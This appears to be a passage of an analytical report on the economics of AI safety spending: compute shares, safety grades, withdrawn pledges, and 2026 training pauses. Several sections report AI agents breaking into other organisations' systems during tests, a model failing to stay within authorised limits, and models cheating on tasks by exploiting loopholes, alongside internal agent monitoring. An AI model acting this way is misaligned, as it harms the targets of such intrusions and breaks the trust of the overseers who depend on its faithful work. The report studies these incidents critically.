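Investors might reward safety if they could compare suppliers. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures about how companies develop and deploy AI, which insurers, auditors and customers could also use. They value an investment as

E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is its expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A safety measure can therefore raise a company's value by making its profits less uncertain, as well as by reducing its expected losses.

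For a scribe supplier that bears a tenth of the $100 million harm, monitoring reduces the expected loss by $0.2 million. If the supplier faces no other risk, monitoring also reduces σ from about $1.7 million to $1.0 million, by the standard formula for an event that either happens or doesn't. An investor with a λ of 0.5 would value monitoring at nearly $0.6 million in total. Disclosure would make monitoring almost three times as valuable to the supplier as the expected saving alone, but still not worth $1 million. The real effect on σ would be smaller, because a young company faces many larger risks, such as running out of money.

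The formula includes only the investor's potential gains and losses. A disclosure that an AI scribe often puts false diagnoses in patients' records would lower the supplier's value if investors expected lawsuits or lost sales. If patients can't prove who harmed them and hospitals don't notice the errors, investors have no financial reason to care.

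## What suppliers spend on safety and what has made them change

An investor who wanted to reward safer suppliers would have trouble finding out what any of them spends on safety. Anthropic has published one figure. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power (compute) the company used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% in the part of that R&D driven by AI systems.

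News reports differ on what these figures cover. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out how models reach their answers) and evaluations. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes safety monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the figures conservative and points out that some safety research needs experts more than compute. A single week may also be unusual.

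### What 6% might be worth

Anthropic's IPO prospectus allows a rough estimate of its spending on safety compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety compute cost about $360 million, or 2% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. Anthropic spent about 19% of revenue on marketing and payments to sales partners. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because the $360 million excludes its safety researchers' salaries.

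The compute is also worth more to Anthropic than it costs. Customers want more of it than the company has, and in those six months they paid about $6.80 for every dollar Anthropic spent on serving them. At that rate, moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety would give up about $680 million of revenue. Taking it from model development would not reduce revenue at first but would delay the next release. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also acknowledged in that draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

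In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers whether a regulator should take compute for safety from capability research or from customers' current use. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models. If customers value better models enough, the loss is smaller when the compute comes from their current use. In the main example, taking compute from current use early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The regulator in this model controls the whole division of compute. If a laboratory controlled the compute not set aside for safety, it might respond by speeding up, as in Gan's model of three competing laboratories.

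### Staff, testing time and grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine model developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked the companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but gave no numbers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, but outsiders cannot tell from its answer whether 2% or 20% of them work on safety.

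In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests of new models from months to days, and that some testers blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. A year later, the Index asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release. The two companies that answered both chose "more than two weeks" over "more than three". Two to three weeks may be enough for automated tests, but it is too short to reveal harms that build up over months.

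OpenAI also told the institute that its outside tests finished after it had given the model to many of its staff, so the tests could not prevent harm from internal use. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to a model after the final safety tests, and the summary it published with the model did not mention the changes.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts based the grades on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a company that did careful work in private would score badly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence in October 2025, which has more to do with its politics than with its safety work. The grades are therefore a poor substitute for figures on spending.

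In Strauss and colleagues' sample, 18% of the five companies' papers on generative AI dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 13% at the six universities. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release and paid less attention to what happens afterwards. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen, but notes that the company's product teams may simply have begun to publish more.

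A long safety report can also rest on weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk. METR's criticism of the argument was not a finding that the risk was high. Companies that publish no such reports avoid this kind of criticism.

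### Why there is no audited total

Company accounts divide spending into broad categories, such as R&D, marketing and the cost of serving customers, that don't separate safety from other work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides what share each workload gets. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research and called the returns on safety spending unclear.

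To total a supplier's safety spending, an auditor would first have to decide what counts as safety. Suppose a supplier spends $100 million on R&D, including $5 million on testing whether its model could help to build weapons and $25 million on making the model follow instructions and fabricate less. Customers will pay for the second kind of work, as they did when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Safety's share is 5% if the auditor counts only work with no commercial use, and 30% if everything that reduces harm counts. To detect under-investment, the auditor would also need to know how much more safety work would have been worthwhile, and accounts don't contain that information.

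Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has the same double purpose. An automatic monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform, and staff review about 50 of the most serious cases a week. These checks can protect outsiders from misbehaving agents, but they also protect Anthropic's code and data.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, with details such as who ran it and on which model, and publish totals for each type of work. They think companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show whether capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example, but less useful for checking a safety share that may be only 6%.

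The overlap between safety and capability also matters for regulation. Gan found that a laboratory loses little by committing a fixed share of its resources to safety before it knows which methods will work, unless the safety work also makes its models more capable.

None of these figures covers the smaller companies that sell AI to hospitals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that this work is not keeping pace with AI use. Adopting a policy costs little, so this is weak evidence about spending. Even with figures from every scribe supplier, comparing the share of revenue each spends on safety could mislead, because fixed costs take up much more of a small supplier's revenue.

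### Promises that companies withdrew

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold, it would have been only 2% of the total. Fortune reported in 2024, from interviews with people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Its two leaders left that May, and OpenAI disbanded it. OpenAI published no record of the team's compute, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only after people had left.

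Anthropic had made a different promise, to stop building AI tools if it believed it could no longer control them and ensure they were safe, as Sarah Myers West explains in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

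A company can defend such a change by citing the models of racing described earlier, in which a company that pauses alone may achieve little. But customers and investors can place little reliance on a promise that the company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

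In September OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to a new incident in a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to the events of the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

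The table lists these decisions, together with an earlier one by Anthropic to delay its Mythos model.

| When | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos | The model showed great skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | A public incident |
| August | Anthropic paused riskier training | Public incidents |
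| September | OpenAI paused most work with tools | A new incident or the summer's events, depending on the report |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests |

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

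Anthropic had already promised to go further by giving outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the compute share. OpenAI made a similar promise. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and brought in evaluators whom Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded".

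OpenAI may have made good use of the time between its two models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises independent results that the testing company Gray Swan published for many models in December. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, exploiting loopholes to score well in 0.8% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's best models and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. But cheating on a task is only one way a model can exceed its authority, and nobody has published results from the same test for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is a guess that the newer model improved.

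Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and sold shares in November. In the prospectus, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. He also notes that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects them from shareholders who want faster releases, but the founders decide whether to use that protection for safety.

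### Whether the pauses show earlier neglect

The pauses were probably expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales. A three-week delay would cost about $390 million, more than the estimated $360 million for half a year of safety compute. A company that accepts such losses is not pausing only for publicity, so the pauses are evidence that suppliers respond to risk.

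If spending a fraction of that money earlier would have prevented the incidents, the companies may have been spending too little even by their own standards, depending on what managers could have known at the time. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an incident that would cost the supplier $1 billion. Managers who put that chance at 2% expect the safeguard to save $10 million a year, so it is reasonable for them to decline it. If an incident then leads them to raise their estimate to 10%, the expected saving rises to $50 million a year and buying the safeguard becomes reasonable.

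But suppose the incident would also cost other people $4 billion. The safeguard would then have been worth $50 million to society even when the chance was 2%. So a supplier can respond sensibly to news about risk and still under-invest, and both readings of the pauses can be true. And if managers believed the chance was 2% only because they had avoided testing, their ignorance was part of the under-investment.

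Internal records from before July would help settle the matter by showing whether staff asked for better safeguards and managers refused. California's suit against OpenAI may reveal some of these records. OpenAI's own account already suggests that its monitoring was too weak. It says it identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

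It would also help to know how companies treat faults that no outsider has heard about. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because the company acted on its own test results before the public had the model. But regulators and reporters were watching OpenAI closely by then, and it might have released a similar model a year earlier, under less scrutiny.

Anthropic delayed Mythos before the summer's incidents, which counts against the claim that companies act only after public embarrassment. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei listed the delay among several costly decisions, along with strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions cost the company a great deal, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several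 cases. A company short of compute may also lose less by restricting a model that is expensive to run.

Calvin's own list included the February revision, huge compute contracts, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the summer's incidents were best explained by a misconfigured test. The company later backed away from the letter. Like Merck when Vioxx patients had heart attacks, Anthropic first gave the more reassuring explanation.

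The summer's events were evidence of how any developer's agents might behave. If companies respond to risk, Google, Meta and xAI should also have spent more on safeguards, even though they had no incident of their own. If companies respond to bad publicity, only OpenAI and Anthropic should have spent more. Comparable compute figures from all five would help to distinguish these explanations, but only Anthropic has a figure here. Its July sample predates its own pauses. It plans to publish such measurements regularly, so later figures could show whether safety's share of compute rose and whether it stayed up after attention faded.

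On present evidence, OpenAI seems to have under-invested in monitoring before July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed course when the consequences of carrying on became obvious. The evidence is too thin to say whether Anthropic had also spent too little by its own standards, or whether either company now spends enough.

### When charities pay for safety research

Charities and governments also fund safety research, and some people who advise donors worry that this money replaces what companies would have spent anyway. In Baker's example, a company spent $13.3 million on safety because any further dollar would have saved it less than a dollar. If a charity paid for $10 million of the same work, the company could reach the same level of safety by spending only $3.3 million, and it might spend the $10 million it saved on capability research. The charity would improve safety only if it gave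 more than $13.3 million.

The problem is worst for work that companies have commercial reasons to do themselves, such as making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more reliably. If the charity publishes the results, several companies can cut their budgets at once. Research that companies seldom publish, such as work on persuasion or medical uses, is a safer choice for a donor because it probably replaces less company spending. Independent tests may even increase companies' spending, because a poor result gives them something to fix.

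Sometimes the outside funder is not independent of the supplier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, with "AI resilience" (including independent testing and safety research) as a core area. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in the savings if its grants replaced the company's own spending.

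The same advisers also raise the possibility that, if companies and governments act mainly after visible accidents, research that prevents small accidents may delay the rules and spending that would prevent large ones. This gives donors a reason to support people who investigate near misses and explain them to lawmakers. It is still worth fixing known faults, because small accidents hurt people too and governments may not respond to them.

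The theory assumes that companies adjust their budgets dollar for dollar, but they may not. A company's safety team may not know what a charity is funding, and it may learn something from the charity's work that makes its own more productive. Donors could learn more by funding a random selection of equally promising projects and checking whether companies did the unfunded ones themselves.
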